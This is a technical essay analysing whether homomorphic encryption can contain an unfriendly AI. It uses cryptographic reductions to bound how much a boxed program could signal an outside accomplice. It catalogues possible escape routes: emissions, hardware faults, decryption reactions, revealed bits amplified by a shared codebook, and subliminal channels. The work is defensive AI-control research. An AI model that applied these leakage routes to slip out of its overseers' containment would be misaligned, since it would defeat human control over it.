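That argument needs an exact definition of security, such as semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing a message's ciphertext gives an observer with realistic computing power almost no help in working out anything about the message.

An equivalent definition takes the form of a game, known as IND-CPA, between an attacker and a key holder:

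1. The key holder generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation key.
2. The attacker picks any two messages of the same length.
3. The key holder secretly flips a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it with fresh encryption coins, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker does whatever computation they like and guesses which message it was.

The attacker's advantage is how often they answer "the second message" when that is correct, minus how often they give that answer when it is wrong. Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives an advantage of 1. A scheme has chosen-plaintext security if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has a negligible advantage.

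The messages must have the same length because encryption doesn't hide a message's length. The attacker receives the evaluation key because the evaluator also has it. The encryption's security then depends on the assumption of circular security.

The attacker can choose the messages, and a message can be a program, so the definition already covers an accomplice who knows every line of the boxed program's code. Like the attacker, that accomplice knows both possible messages and still can't tell which one is inside the ciphertext.

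### Turning the accomplice into an attacker

Christiano's claim in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* was that anyone who could detect the AI from outside would have broken the encryption. To prove it, let E stand for everything that anyone could measure about the evaluator during the run. Then

E = L(pk, evk, c₀, r, noise)

Here pk is the public key, evk is the evaluation key, and c₀ is the ciphertext that contains the boxed program and its data. (For now, we assume all the data is there at the start.) r stands for any random numbers the evaluator generates, and "noise" covers everything else that affects the hardware, such as the temperature of the room. L is the function that turns all this into power, heat, sound and radio waves. Nobody knows exactly what L is, and it may be extremely complicated, but its inputs do not include the secret key or the encryption coins.

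Now suppose the accomplice can tell from E whether the machine is running the boxed program, P1, or a harmless program, P0. P0 might do nothing at all, with padding to make it as long as P1. An attacker who wants to win the chosen-plaintext game can then hire the accomplice:

1. The attacker submits P0 and P1 as the two messages and receives c₀, an encryption of one of them.
2. The attacker loads c₀ onto a real evaluator and runs it for the usual number of cycles.
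3. The attacker records the emissions and gives the recording to the accomplice, along with c₀ and the public keys.
4. The accomplice says which program was running, and the attacker gives the same answer.

None of these steps requires the secret key. The accomplice sees exactly what they would see when spying on a real box, so they are right just as often. If they do noticeably better than chance, so does the attacker, who has then broken the encryption. Therefore, if the encryption is secure, the accomplice can't tell a superintelligence from a program that does nothing.

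Cryptographers call this kind of proof a reduction. It shows that reading the emissions is at least as hard as breaking the encryption, but it does not prove that the encryption is secure.

The proof uses the evaluator as part of the attack. The attacker can switch the machine on and measure what it emits, without having to understand it or calculate its emissions. The argument therefore doesn't require a list of channels. If the accomplice has an instrument that detects a signal from the hardware that no physicist has noticed, the attacker can use the same instrument. The data-dependent clock speeds that Wang and colleagues discovered were just as harmless to an encrypted program before anyone knew about them.

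Shortcuts in the software are also harmless, because the attacker's machine takes them too. The schedule must depend only on things the attacker also has. An evaluator that stopped as soon as the boxed program finished would break this rule, because it would rely on decrypted information that the attacker couldn't reproduce.

Chosen-plaintext security is a claim about computation, but a processor with an antenna beside it is a physical object, so the proof has to assume that this object can't do anything that is infeasible for computers. Otherwise, the hardware might somehow solve learning with errors and reveal the hidden bits through its emissions. Anyone could then use the hardware to decrypt other people's messages. The argument therefore requires the encryption to be secure against every machine that people can actually build, including this processor.

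### Machines with something to hide

Most research on leaky hardware deals with a harder case, in which the machine contains a secret. In *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin developed a general theory of such machines. They described a leak as a function of the machine's internal state, the measurement the observer chooses, and random noise. They also made the same assumption about physics as the one above, that the leaked information can feasibly be computed from the internal state.

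If the internal state includes a secret key, the theory has to limit the leak, because an observer who could measure everything would read the key. Micali and Reyzin therefore assumed that data leaks only while the machine is using it, not while it is stored.

Ali Juma and Yevgeniy Vahlis applied homomorphic encryption to this problem in *Protecting Cryptographic Keys against Continual Leakage* (2010). They wanted a device that could use a secret key repeatedly while an observer measured it. Their method keeps the key encrypted and computes on it homomorphically, but the device must also decrypt to produce readable results. They therefore kept the assumption that only active data leaks, and added a small component that leaks nothing, although it never handles the key they are protecting.

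The evaluator in Christiano's box doesn't decrypt anything, so it needs neither protection, even if it leaks its entire memory at every step.

### Sending a longer message

So far, the accomplice has only tried to tell whether the boxed program is running. Now suppose the program tries to send the accomplice a k-bit message, such as a 20-bit number.

The attacker picks a message at random and includes it in the boxed program's data. This program, P1, does all it can to send the message. P0 is again a harmless program of the same length, without the message. The attacker runs the evaluator as before, and the accomplice writes down a guess at the message. If the guess is right, the attacker answers P1; otherwise, P0.

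When the harmless program is running, the emissions have nothing to do with the message, so the accomplice's chance of getting it right is exactly 1 in 2ᵏ. If their chance is any higher when the boxed program is running, the difference is the attacker's advantage. Therefore

chance of decoding the message ≤ 2⁻ᵏ + advantage

The first term is the accomplice's chance of guessing the message blindly, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. The message has to be random because an accomplice can predict some messages without measuring anything. For example, if the boxed program always sends "hello", someone who has read its code already knows the message.

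This also answers the critic's point, and Lampson's, that any leak above zero is enough. Someone with a faint signal can normally repeat the message many times so that the noise averages out. The proof already allows for this, because its accomplice has the recording of the whole run and can average it, filter it or apply any error-correcting code. The limit applies to whatever the accomplice can extract from the whole recording, rather than to each second of it. If the owners run the program many times under the same key, they can treat all the runs as one long run.

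### Putting numbers on it

"Negligible" is too vague for someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous AI. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (1997), Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai and colleagues made security claims more precise by relating an attacker's advantage to the exact resources the attacker uses.

Under one common convention, an encryption scheme has security level λ if any attacker's advantage in attacking a single encrypted bit is at most the attacker's work divided by 2^λ. With λ = 128, an attacker who does 2⁸⁰ operations has an advantage of at most 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁴⁸.

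A boxed program has far more than one bit. To get from P0 to P1, imagine replacing the encrypted bits of one program with those of the other, one at a time. Each replacement changes the accomplice's behaviour by at most the advantage for a single bit. With n bits, the total change is at most n times as large:

advantage ≤ n × work / 2^λ

Suppose the program and its data contain 2³⁰ bits, which is about 134 megabytes, and the total work is 2⁸⁰ operations, which would take two weeks on a computer that did a billion billion operations per second. The accomplice's advantage is then at most 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁸ = 2⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. Including lucky guesses, their chance of decoding a 20-bit message is at most about 1 in 210,000.

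A larger program soon exhausts this margin:

| Security level λ | Total work | Encrypted bits | Limit on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2⁸⁰ | 2³⁰ | 2⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000 |
| 128 | 2⁹⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | 2², which is no limit at all |
| 256 | 2⁹⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁶ |

An advantage can never be more than 1, so a limit of 4 doesn't constrain it. Raising λ to 256 solves the problem but makes the ciphertexts larger and the computation slower.

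The total work of the attacker in the proof includes the accomplice's analysis and the evaluator's whole run, which includes all of the boxed program's own computation. That computation has to count because the boxed program might use the entire run to try to break the encryption from the inside.

Homomorphic encryption is slow, so this part of the budget allows fewer program steps than it seems to. *FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that each step takes the evaluator between a thousand and a million operations. At that rate, 2⁸⁰ operations leave room for only about 2⁶⁰ to 2⁷⁰ steps. The same fast computer could run that many unencrypted steps in one second to twenty minutes. Boxing a large AI would therefore require a security level well above 128.

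The limit also depends on the convention used to measure security. Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter argued in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2018) that for guessing games like this one, the work should be divided by the square of the advantage. A scheme that has 128-bit security only in this weaker sense gives no useful limit even in the first row of the table. With 256 bits, the limit in that row is still tiny, at 2⁻⁵⁸.

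When the formula gives no limit, the proof fails, but the accomplice would still need a method of attack to read anything, and more ciphertexts don't supply one. The factor of n allows for the possibility that tiny advantages on separate bits add up perfectly. A more obvious attack would be to find the secret key, which would reveal all the bits at once. Under the first convention, 2⁹⁰ operations would give at most about a 2⁻³⁸ chance of finding it at the 128-bit level, or 1 in 275 billion, however many bits there were to read.

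### Could the program damage the machine?

A boxed program might try to affect the outside world without sending anyone a message, for example by making the hardware malfunction. Ordinary programs can sometimes do this through Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly reading one part of a computer's memory flips bits in neighboring parts. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) explains that this can let a program change memory it has no permission to access.

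The effect varies a lot between machines. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three Nvidia GPUs, spending 30 hours on each section of memory it examined, and found eight flipped bits on one model, the A6000, and none on the other two.

The boxed program can't choose which memory to read repeatedly, since the evaluator follows its own schedule. But the values stored in the memory can also affect whether a bit flips, and the boxed program does influence those. The same proof deals with this possibility. Choose any physical event that people can check for, such as a flipped bit at a certain address, a crash or a fire. The attacker runs the evaluator and answers P1 if the event happens and P0 if it doesn't. If the boxed program made the event noticeably more likely, the attacker would win the game too often. So

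chance of the event under P1 ≤ chance of the event under P0 + advantage

Suppose a harmless program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running into a memory error. In the first example in the table, the boxed program could raise that chance by at most 1 in 262,000. The hardware can still fail. If running any encrypted program for a month makes the machine catch fire, running the boxed program for a month will too.

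The argument still holds after a fault. A flipped bit might corrupt the interpreter and make the evaluator do something unintended, such as sending its memory over a network. That behaviour is still part of L and depends only on ciphertexts, public keys and noise. The same is true if the evaluator has a virus. The virus could send its own messages, but it couldn't read the boxed program's messages or pass them on in a form that the accomplice could read.

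The limit applies only to events that people can check for without the secret key. Someone with the key could notice, for instance, that the memory errors had mostly hit ciphertexts that encrypt a 1. The accomplice, who lacks the key, can't tell which ciphertexts those are.

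## Why adapting its actions does not help the program

The messages in the chosen-plaintext game are fixed once the attacker submits them, but a boxed AI can try something, observe the result, and choose its next action accordingly, perhaps billions of times in one run. A critic could reasonably doubt that a theorem about fixed messages applies to such a program. Cryptographers take adaptive attackers more seriously because some schemes that are secure against queries fixed in advance can be broken when the attacker chooses each query after seeing the last answer.

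In this game, the boxed program is the message and the accomplice is the attacker. "Try A; if it works, do B, otherwise do C" is an adaptive plan, but its text stays the same while someone carries it out. The source code of an AI that learns and rewrites itself is a much longer text of the same kind.

The game also lets the attacker choose the messages after seeing the public keys. Somebody could therefore have designed the boxed program for these particular keys, this evaluator and this accomplice's instruments. The reduction works for any program of the right length, whatever strategy it uses.

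### Adapting inside the box

Suppose first that the program receives no new input after the start and adapts simply by doing the opposite of what it did last time. In the toy scheme with q = 64, the list (17, 42) came with b = 36 for a hidden 0 and b = 4 for a hidden 1. To flip the hidden bit, the evaluator adds 32 to b modulo 64, which turns 36 into 4 or 4 into 36.

An accomplice who sees the 36 already knows that a 4 comes next, whatever the hidden bit is, so they learn nothing new from the second ciphertext.

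The same is true of a whole run. Let c₀ be the ciphertext that contains the program, and let F be one cycle of the interpreter. Then

c₁ = F(evk, c₀), c₂ = F(evk, c₁), c₃ = F(evk, c₂), and so on.

Anyone who has c₀ and the evaluation key can compute the entire sequence of ciphertexts. If the accomplice could recognise the boxed program from the millionth ciphertext, an attacker with only c₀ and the evaluation key could run a million cycles, show the accomplice the result, and win the game. Processing a ciphertext can therefore make it easier to distinguish only through work that the attacker could have done anyway, and the security limit already includes that work.

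Every decision the program makes is part of this sequence. The program may experience the millionth cycle as a choice, but the ciphertext the evaluator produces in that cycle was already determined when the evaluator received c₀.

Being able to compute on ciphertexts does weaken some encryption schemes. If a fully homomorphic scheme lets anyone check whether two ciphertexts encrypt the same message, a known attack breaks it in less than exponential time, and a quantum computer could break it efficiently. These attacks don't work on schemes that use fresh randomness for each encryption, which prevents such checks.

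A reader of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggested that the AI could use its own public key to encrypt random things until one of the ciphertexts looked like a readable message. Christiano replied in the comments that the AI can't predict what the real ciphertexts look like, because it doesn't know the random coins. Any ciphertext the AI makes is data inside the box, so the evaluator holds only an encryption of it.

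### Feedback from outside

Suppose the owners put an antenna next to the evaluator, encrypt its readings, and feed them to the program once a second. The program can then measure its own emissions and experiment with them. Suppose also that the accomplice can send it encrypted messages, such as advice to try longer pulses. Later ciphertexts now depend on these new inputs as well as on c₀, and the contents of the inputs depend on what the machine has emitted so far.

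The proof needs only a small change. The attacker measures the emissions of their own evaluator, encrypts the readings with the public key, and feeds in the ciphertexts just as the owners would. They do the same with the accomplice's messages. The proof would still work if the accomplice encrypted those messages and knew the coins used, because the coins for c₀ would still be secret. The whole feedback loop therefore runs during the attack, and the attacker still wins the game if the accomplice can tell the boxed program from a harmless one.

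Private data is harder to deal with. Suppose the owners give the program a new confidential file every hour and worry that it will pass the contents to the accomplice. The attacker can't encrypt a file they have never seen. *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting* (Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali, 2000) makes the general point that having the public key doesn't help an attacker encrypt a message they don't know.

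A longer version of the game covers this case. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) define it in the full version of *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* and call it left-or-right indistinguishability. With public keys, it goes like this:

1. The key holder generates the keys, gives the attacker the public ones, and secretly flips a coin.
2. The attacker submits two messages of the same length, a left one and a right one.
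3. The key holder encrypts the left message if the coin came up heads and the right one if it came up tails.
4. The attacker studies the ciphertext, does any computation they like, and submits another pair. They can do this up to q times, and the same coin decides every time.
5. The attacker says whether they have been getting the left messages or the right ones.

The left messages are a harmless program followed by blank files, and the right messages are the boxed program followed by real files. The attacker can choose the tenth pair based on everything the machine emitted while processing the first nine. This matches a program that acts, receives new data and acts again.

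### What the extra ciphertexts cost

Any scheme that is secure in the one-message game is also secure in the left-or-right game, but the attacker's advantage can be up to q times as large. The proof, known as a hybrid argument, replaces one message at a time, just as the security limit came from replacing one bit at a time. Here it is for three ciphertexts, using four imaginary runs:

| Run | First ciphertext | Second ciphertext | Third ciphertext |
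|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | left | left |
| B | right | left | left |
| C | right | right | left |
| D | right | right | right |

Suppose the accomplice answers "right" 30 percentage points more often in run D than in run A. At least one of the three steps from A to D must then account for 10 points or more. Let's say it is the step from B to C.

These two runs differ only in the second ciphertext, so the attacker can use them to win the one-message game. The attacker knows both messages in every pair, so they can encrypt the right message of the first pair, submit the second pair as the challenge, and encrypt the left message of the third pair. They don't know in advance which step makes the biggest difference, but if they pick one at random, their average advantage is a third of 30 points, or 10 points.

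The argument also works if the accomplice adapts. Changing the second ciphertext might lead them to ask for a different third pair, but each row of the table specifies only whether to encrypt the left or the right message, not what the messages are.

For the box, the number of encrypted bits in the security limit therefore has to include any private data that arrives during the run. In the earlier example, a program of 2³⁰ bits gave the accomplice an advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁸. If the owners also give the program 2³⁰ bits of private files, the limit doubles to 2⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. The sensor readings and the accomplice's messages don't count towards the total, because the attacker can encrypt them without help.

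Bellare, Desai and colleagues also show that the factor q sometimes reflects a real loss of security. They modify a secure scheme so that it picks a random number from 1 to q at each encryption and sends the message unencrypted if the number is 1. If q is 1,000, a single message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed, but someone who encrypts 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of exposing at least one. A general proof therefore cannot avoid the factor, though proofs for particular schemes sometimes can. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali almost eliminate it for El Gamal, an older public-key scheme.

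They also compare their game with one by Baudron, Pointcheval and Stern, in which the attacker has to submit all the pairs at the start. Both games are equivalent to the original single-message game as far as whether the attacker's advantage is negligible. So a scheme that hides messages fixed at the start also hides messages the attacker chooses during the game, and only the size of the attacker's advantage can differ.

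The owners might also run the same program several times, with a new key each time. This can be dangerous with weaker encryption. For example, if someone uses basic RSA with the common exponent 3 to send one message to three people, anyone who sees the three ciphertexts can combine them to recover the message. The theorem rules out such attacks on schemes with chosen-plaintext security. Only the factor changes, becoming q times the number of keys.

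The accomplice can therefore send messages into the box, telling the program the news, describing exactly what the antenna picked up, and suggesting improvements. The program can understand all of these messages but has no way to reply.

This requires the inputs to arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on hidden data. If the program could request readings at any time, somebody would have to decrypt those requests, and the program could use them to signal.

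### A program that knows its own key

The evaluation key contains an encryption of the secret key. This is an ordinary ciphertext, so the interpreter could copy it into the program's memory, by design or because of a bug. The program could then read the secret key as ordinary data within the encrypted computation. If it also received copies of the evaluator's ciphertexts, it could decrypt all of them.

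Even this doesn't let the program signal. The interpreter only copies a public ciphertext from one place to another, which the attacker's machine can do too. The run still depends only on c₀, the public keys, inputs that the attacker can supply, and noise. If the program used the key to put a readable pattern into the emissions, the attacker could run the same program, show the accomplice the pattern, and win the game. The program has no way to give its key to the accomplice, who needs it.

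This argument assumes that the encryption is still secure when attackers have the evaluation key. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) calls this weak circular security, which means the scheme has chosen-plaintext security even if the attacker also receives encryptions of the bits of the secret key. Ordinary chosen-plaintext security doesn't guarantee this, because its definition only lets attackers submit messages they know, and they don't know the secret key.

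An encryption scheme can be secure for ordinary messages but unsafe for encrypting its own secret key. For example, someone could modify a secure scheme so that the encryption procedure first checks whether the message is the secret key and, if it is, publishes it unencrypted. (The procedure can check by encrypting a few random messages with the public key and testing whether the message, used as a key, decrypts them.) Ordinary messages remain secure because an attacker could only exploit the flaw by already having the key, but once someone encrypts the key, everyone can read it.

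This trick fails if people encrypt the key one bit at a time, because one bit of a key looks like any other bit, but researchers have found more elaborate counterexamples for that case. *Secure Quantum Extraction Protocols* (2019) notes that lockable obfuscation can be used to build counterexamples to circular security. Lockable obfuscation hides a program that reveals a secret only if its computation produces a particular hidden value.

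Somebody deliberately built the flaw into each of these schemes. Nobody knows of an attack of this kind on the standard schemes, but nobody has proved them safe either. According to *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022), the ordinary learning with errors assumption gives homomorphic encryption for computations up to a depth chosen in advance, while computations of any length require a circular version of the assumption. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

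The owners of a box fix the length of the run in advance anyway, so they could avoid the circular assumption by using a chain of keys. They would encrypt the first secret key under the second public key, the second secret key under the third public key, and so on. Each bootstrap would then move the data from one key to the next.

The security proof starts at the end of the chain. Nobody publishes an encryption of the last secret key, so an observer can't tell whether the ciphertexts under it contain the second-to-last key or just zeros. This lets us replace them with encryptions of zeros. After that, the second-to-last key isn't encrypted anywhere either, so the same step can be repeated back to the first key. In this arrangement, the program could read the keys to its old ciphertexts but not the key to its current ones.

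The drawback of using a separate set of keys for each level of bootstrapping is that the key material grows with the depth of the computation. A run with a million levels would need a million sets of keys. Using one key for everything is much more practical, but then the owners have to rely on circular security.

### New data that depends on the key

So far, the program has got the secret key from the evaluation key. The situation is different if someone outside the box encrypts new data that depends on the secret key. Suppose one of the owners' sensors picks up radio noise from the key holder's device during decryption. The readings contain traces of the key, and the owners encrypt the readings and feed them to the program.

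The attacker can't reproduce these inputs without the secret key. Weak circular security doesn't cover them, because it only allows for encryptions of the key's individual bits. In the scheme that publishes its own key, for example, an evaluation key that encrypts the bits one at a time would be harmless, but encrypting the whole key as one message would reveal it.

A scheme has key-dependent message security if it can safely encrypt data that depends on its own key. The form of the data matters here too. The survey *Homomorphic Encryption* (2013) describes a scheme whose designers proved it could safely encrypt its key as a single algebraic object, but bootstrapping needed the key as separate bits, which the proof didn't cover.

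The owners can avoid the problem by keeping anything derived from the secret key, except the evaluation key, out of the program's inputs. The program can still calculate anything from an encrypted key it already has, because the evaluator does that calculation using only public information.

### Decryption on request

The guarantee no longer holds once the key holder decrypts ciphertexts for the program or the accomplice. Cryptographers describe this situation with another game, in which the attacker can also ask the key holder to decrypt any ciphertext except the one the attacker is trying to identify. A scheme that remains secure in this game has chosen-ciphertext security.

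A homomorphic scheme is not secure against an attacker who can ask the key holder to decrypt any ciphertext except the challenge. Suppose the challenge is the list (17, 42) with b = 4. The attacker adds 32 to b, which flips the hidden bit and gives a different ciphertext, with b = 36. The key holder decrypts this one to 0, so the challenge must contain a 1. Apart from the decryption request, the attack uses only the ability to change hidden data without the key, which is what makes a scheme homomorphic.

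In a weaker version of the game, the attacker has to ask all their questions before seeing the challenge. A scheme that publishes an encryption of its secret key is insecure even in this version, because the attacker can ask the key holder to decrypt the encrypted key.

Nobody running a box would decrypt whatever an accomplice sends, but they might publish some of the program's answers, report an error, or rerun the program when a result looks wrong. Each of these reactions reveals something about decrypted data. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) is part of a line of research on attacks that exploit such reactions. Some of these attacks recover the whole secret key.

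If the key holder reveals only a few bits, at fixed times, there is still a limit on what the accomplice can learn. The attacker has no key holder to ask, but they can guess the revealed bits in advance. If there are d of them, the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵈ, and the accomplice then sees exactly what they would see in a real run. So for a k-bit message,

chance of decoding the message ≤ 2ᵈ × (2⁻ᵏ + advantage)

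With an advantage of 2⁻¹⁸, the accomplice's chance of decoding a 20-bit message is at most about 1 in 210,000 before the key holder reveals anything. If the key holder reveals one bit, this limit rises to about 1 in 105,000. After 18 bits, the formula gives no limit.

### Learning by trial and error

Suppose an adaptive program tries to signal to the accomplice by lowering the evaluator's power consumption. It flips one of its bits, checks whether the power falls, and keeps the change if it does. As before, assume that the power depends only on the number of ones in the binary form of b. The bit is currently 0, and its ciphertext is (17, 42) with b = 36, which is 100100 in binary and has two ones.

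The program can't start adapting its actions, because it can't compute which value of the bit would lower the power and it gets no feedback on how the power changed.

If the owner feeds a full, freshly encrypted copy of the evaluator's memory into the box, which is far more feedback than any sensible owner would give, the program can read the list (17, 42) and the 36. It also has its own bit, which is 0. It calculates that a hidden 1 with this list would have b = 4, which is 000100 and has only one 1, so it decides to flip the bit.

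The evaluator can't read this decision, so it can't just add 32 to b. It has to add an encrypted decision bit, which is 1 for "flip" and 0 for "leave it alone". The program made the decision using freshly encrypted data, so the decision's ciphertext has random numbers of its own. Suppose its list is (9, 30), with b = 22 for "flip" and b = 54 for "leave it alone". The evaluator adds the two ciphertexts:

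| Decision | New list | New b | In binary | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | (26, 8) | 36 + 22 = 58 | 111010 | 4 |
| Leave it alone | (26, 8) | 36 + 54 = 90, which wraps round to 26 | 011010 | 3 |

The program flipped the bit correctly, but the result had four 1s instead of the intended one. Leaving the bit alone would have used less power. The program can use this result in another attempt, but its next decision will come with a new list of random numbers, so the information about (17, 42) will no longer apply.

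The proof also covers the better plan a superintelligence would have, because the attacker could run that plan too, including the antenna, the memory copies and the accomplice's advice.

The hardware's power draw sometimes falls by chance, and with enough feedback the program can detect when this happens. The accomplice sees the same low reading, but a harmless program produces low readings just as often, and the program cannot indicate to the accomplice which low reading should count as a signal.

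## Why a shared seed or codebook does not help, and which shared secrets would

However, the program and the accomplice could agree before the run which readings count. Suppose they share a seed, a random number from which both can calculate the same long list of random-looking digits. The accomplice could then use the list to work out when to listen and for what. Radio engineers use a similar trick to recover signals that are much weaker than the noise.

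Suppose the seed gives the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1. To send a 1, the program writes these four bits to memory one after another. To send a 0, it writes the opposite, 0, 1, 1, 0. The accomplice measures the power during each write, adds the readings where the pattern has a 1, and subtracts those where it has a 0.

On an ordinary machine where writing a 1 takes one more unit of power than writing a 0, the total is 2 if the message is 1 and −2 if the message is 0. Noise could hide such a small difference, but over a pattern of a million digits the noise mostly cancels and the signal keeps adding up. Without the seed, an observer wouldn't know which readings to add and which to subtract.

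Now let the evaluator run the same program under the toy scheme, with power that depends only on the number of ones in b:

| Pattern | List a | Ones in b if the message is 1 | Ones in b if the message is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (17, 42) | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | (9, 30) | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | (6, 15) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 − 4 − 3 + 2 = −4 | 2 − 3 − 4 + 1 = −4 |

The totals are equal in this example but can differ with other lists. Even then, a longer pattern doesn't make the message any clearer. Changing the hidden bit adds 32 to b, which flips only the first of its six binary digits. Whether that digit goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 depends on a·s + e, and both are equally likely. A hidden 1 therefore raises the power about half the time and lowers it the other half, so the signal cancels out along with the noise.

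To fix this, the codebook would have to list the first digit of a·s + e for every ciphertext. That digit depends on the secret key and the randomness used in encryption, and the pair chose their seed without knowing either.

### The seed in the chosen-plaintext game

The same conclusion holds for any codebook and any kind of emission. Let z be the seed and C the codebook, a rule that turns z and a message m into a pattern of actions. The program contains z, C and m, and the accomplice has z and C. The seed and codebook can be arbitrarily complex.

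In the chosen-plaintext game, the attacker writes both candidate programs, so they know any seed inside them:

1. The attacker picks z and a random k-bit message m, and writes a program P1 that contains z, C and m.
2. For P0, the attacker copies P1 but replaces m with another random message.
3. The attacker submits both programs, runs the evaluator on the ciphertext that comes back, and gives the accomplice the recording, along with z and C.
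4. If the accomplice names m, the attacker answers P1, and otherwise P0.

The accomplice has everything they would have when spying on a real box, so their chance of decoding the message has the same limit as without a seed, 2⁻ᵏ + advantage. This holds for each z separately, so the pair can't beat the limit by searching for an unusually good seed.

A long seed doesn't raise the limit on the attacker's advantage either. That limit grows only with the number of encrypted bits that differ between P0 and P1, because the attacker can encrypt the identical parts without help. Here only the message differs. For a 20-bit message, with 128-bit security and 2⁸⁰ operations, the advantage is at most 20 × 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 1 in 14 trillion. The earlier limit of 1 in 262,000 was looser because it also covered hiding whether the boxed program was running at all. If the program takes its message from private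 files, the bits of those files count too.

The accomplice may want help with a calculation that involves no secret, such as factoring a huge number. They might know exactly what the program will calculate but lack the computing time to do it themselves. The attacker can check the answer by multiplying the factors. If the accomplice found the factors noticeably more often when the boxed program was running than when a harmless one was, the attacker would win the game.

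With the seed z, the source code and the inputs, the accomplice could run an unencrypted copy of the program and so predict every bit that the boxed version holds in every cycle. But they could do that even if the owners never switched the box on, so no information has left the box.

The pair can even know the evaluator's random numbers in advance, because the attacker runs their own evaluator and can choose those numbers before writing the programs. The proof requires only that the shared secret be independent of the secret key and the encryption coins.

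### A codebook needs something visible

A codebook assigns meanings to patterns of actions, so it helps only if the accomplice can tell those patterns apart.

When there is a signal, though, a codebook can make it far more useful. Suppose the owners publish one decrypted bit. The program and its accomplice can have agreed that 1 means "carry out the plan on page 40", however long the plan is. The accomplice still learns only which of two things the program chose, but that may be enough. Owners who allow a small leak should therefore count the outcomes an observer can distinguish, and assume that each could stand for anything the pair discussed beforehand.

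### Senders who can choose what others see

In other settings, people who share a secret can hide messages from a guard who inspects everything they send. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the problem as two prisoners planning an escape through messages that the warden reads. The problem arose from work on checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. The parties wanted reports that nobody could forge, but the host of the communication channel had to be able to check that the reports contained nothing extra.

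Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gave an example of how this check can fail. Suppose each report has two valid ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts the one it receives and finds nothing wrong, but a receiver who can tell the two apart learns an extra bit from the sender's choice. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Simmons also found much larger channels in digital signatures, which are numbers that prove who sent a message. Some signature schemes require the signer to pick a random number each time. The signer can use a hidden message in place of that number, and a receiver who shares the signer's secret can recover the message. To everyone else, the signature looks ordinary. In the two schemes he examined, the hidden message could be as long as the signed one.

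Steganography means hiding the existence of a message. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that this is possible with almost any kind of communication. Suppose Alice emails Bob, and they share a secret key for a function that turns every possible email into a 0 or a 1, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice writes ordinary emails until the function turns one into a 1, and sends only that one. This takes two drafts on average. Anyone without the key who could tell her emails from ordinary ones could also tell the function's outputs from random bits.

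This is a reduction like the one for the box, except that it protects the people sending the secret message. It also applies to timing. Hopper and colleagues point out that Alice might be able to hide a message solely in the times at which she sends her emails. Their result requires only a channel that is unpredictable enough. A computer's power consumption is unpredictable too, so the result might seem to apply to the box.

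But Alice has to look at her drafts and choose between them. In a later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that secure steganography is impossible unless the sender can sample from the channel in this way.

The boxed program can't choose between ciphertexts of the same bit, even if its owners feed it copies of the evaluator's memory. Suppose it finds two ciphertexts of the bit 0, with b = 36 and b = 54, and tries to make the evaluator keep the first because the codebook gives 36 a meaning. The program's decision is encrypted, so the evaluator has to carry it out with a multiplexer, which selects between the encrypted bits, and here both are 0. The evaluator performs the same operations whichever ciphertext the program chose, and they produce a new ciphertext of 0.

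Alice and Bob don't even need a shared secret. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, gives methods for people who have never met or exchanged one. But the sender must be able to influence what others see, and the boxed program can't do that in any way that the accomplice could detect.

### When the encryption software is the sender

Software can also choose among innocent-looking alternatives. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) describes an algorithm-substitution attack, in which an intelligence agency secretly replaces people's encryption software. The replacement produces ciphertexts that decrypt normally, but instead of picking the encryption coins entirely at random, it picks coins for which a secret function, known only to the agency, turns the ciphertext into the next bit of the user's key.

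An agency that collects 128 of these ciphertexts can recover a 128-bit key. Users who examine the ciphertexts can't detect the attack, even if they know their own keys. It works on schemes that use as few as 7 random bits per message. The original attack covered most such schemes, and Bellare, Jaeger and Kane (2015), in *Mass-surveillance without the State*, extended it to every symmetric scheme that uses random coins. (Symmetric schemes use the same key to encrypt and decrypt.)

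Bellare and colleagues attribute their attack to "the danger of choice". If a message has many valid ciphertexts, an outside observer can't tell whether the software picked one at random. They prove that the attack can't work on a scheme that allows only one valid ciphertext for each message at each point in a conversation. But Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) argue in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* that the proof relies on an assumption that severely limits what the surveillance agency can do.

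A box can't use this defence anyway, because a public-key scheme with chosen-plaintext security must have many possible ciphertexts for every message, as *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* explains. The owners therefore need randomness that neither the boxed program nor the accomplice chose, and encryption software that uses it as the scheme specifies.

### Could the program keep encrypting until something readable appears?

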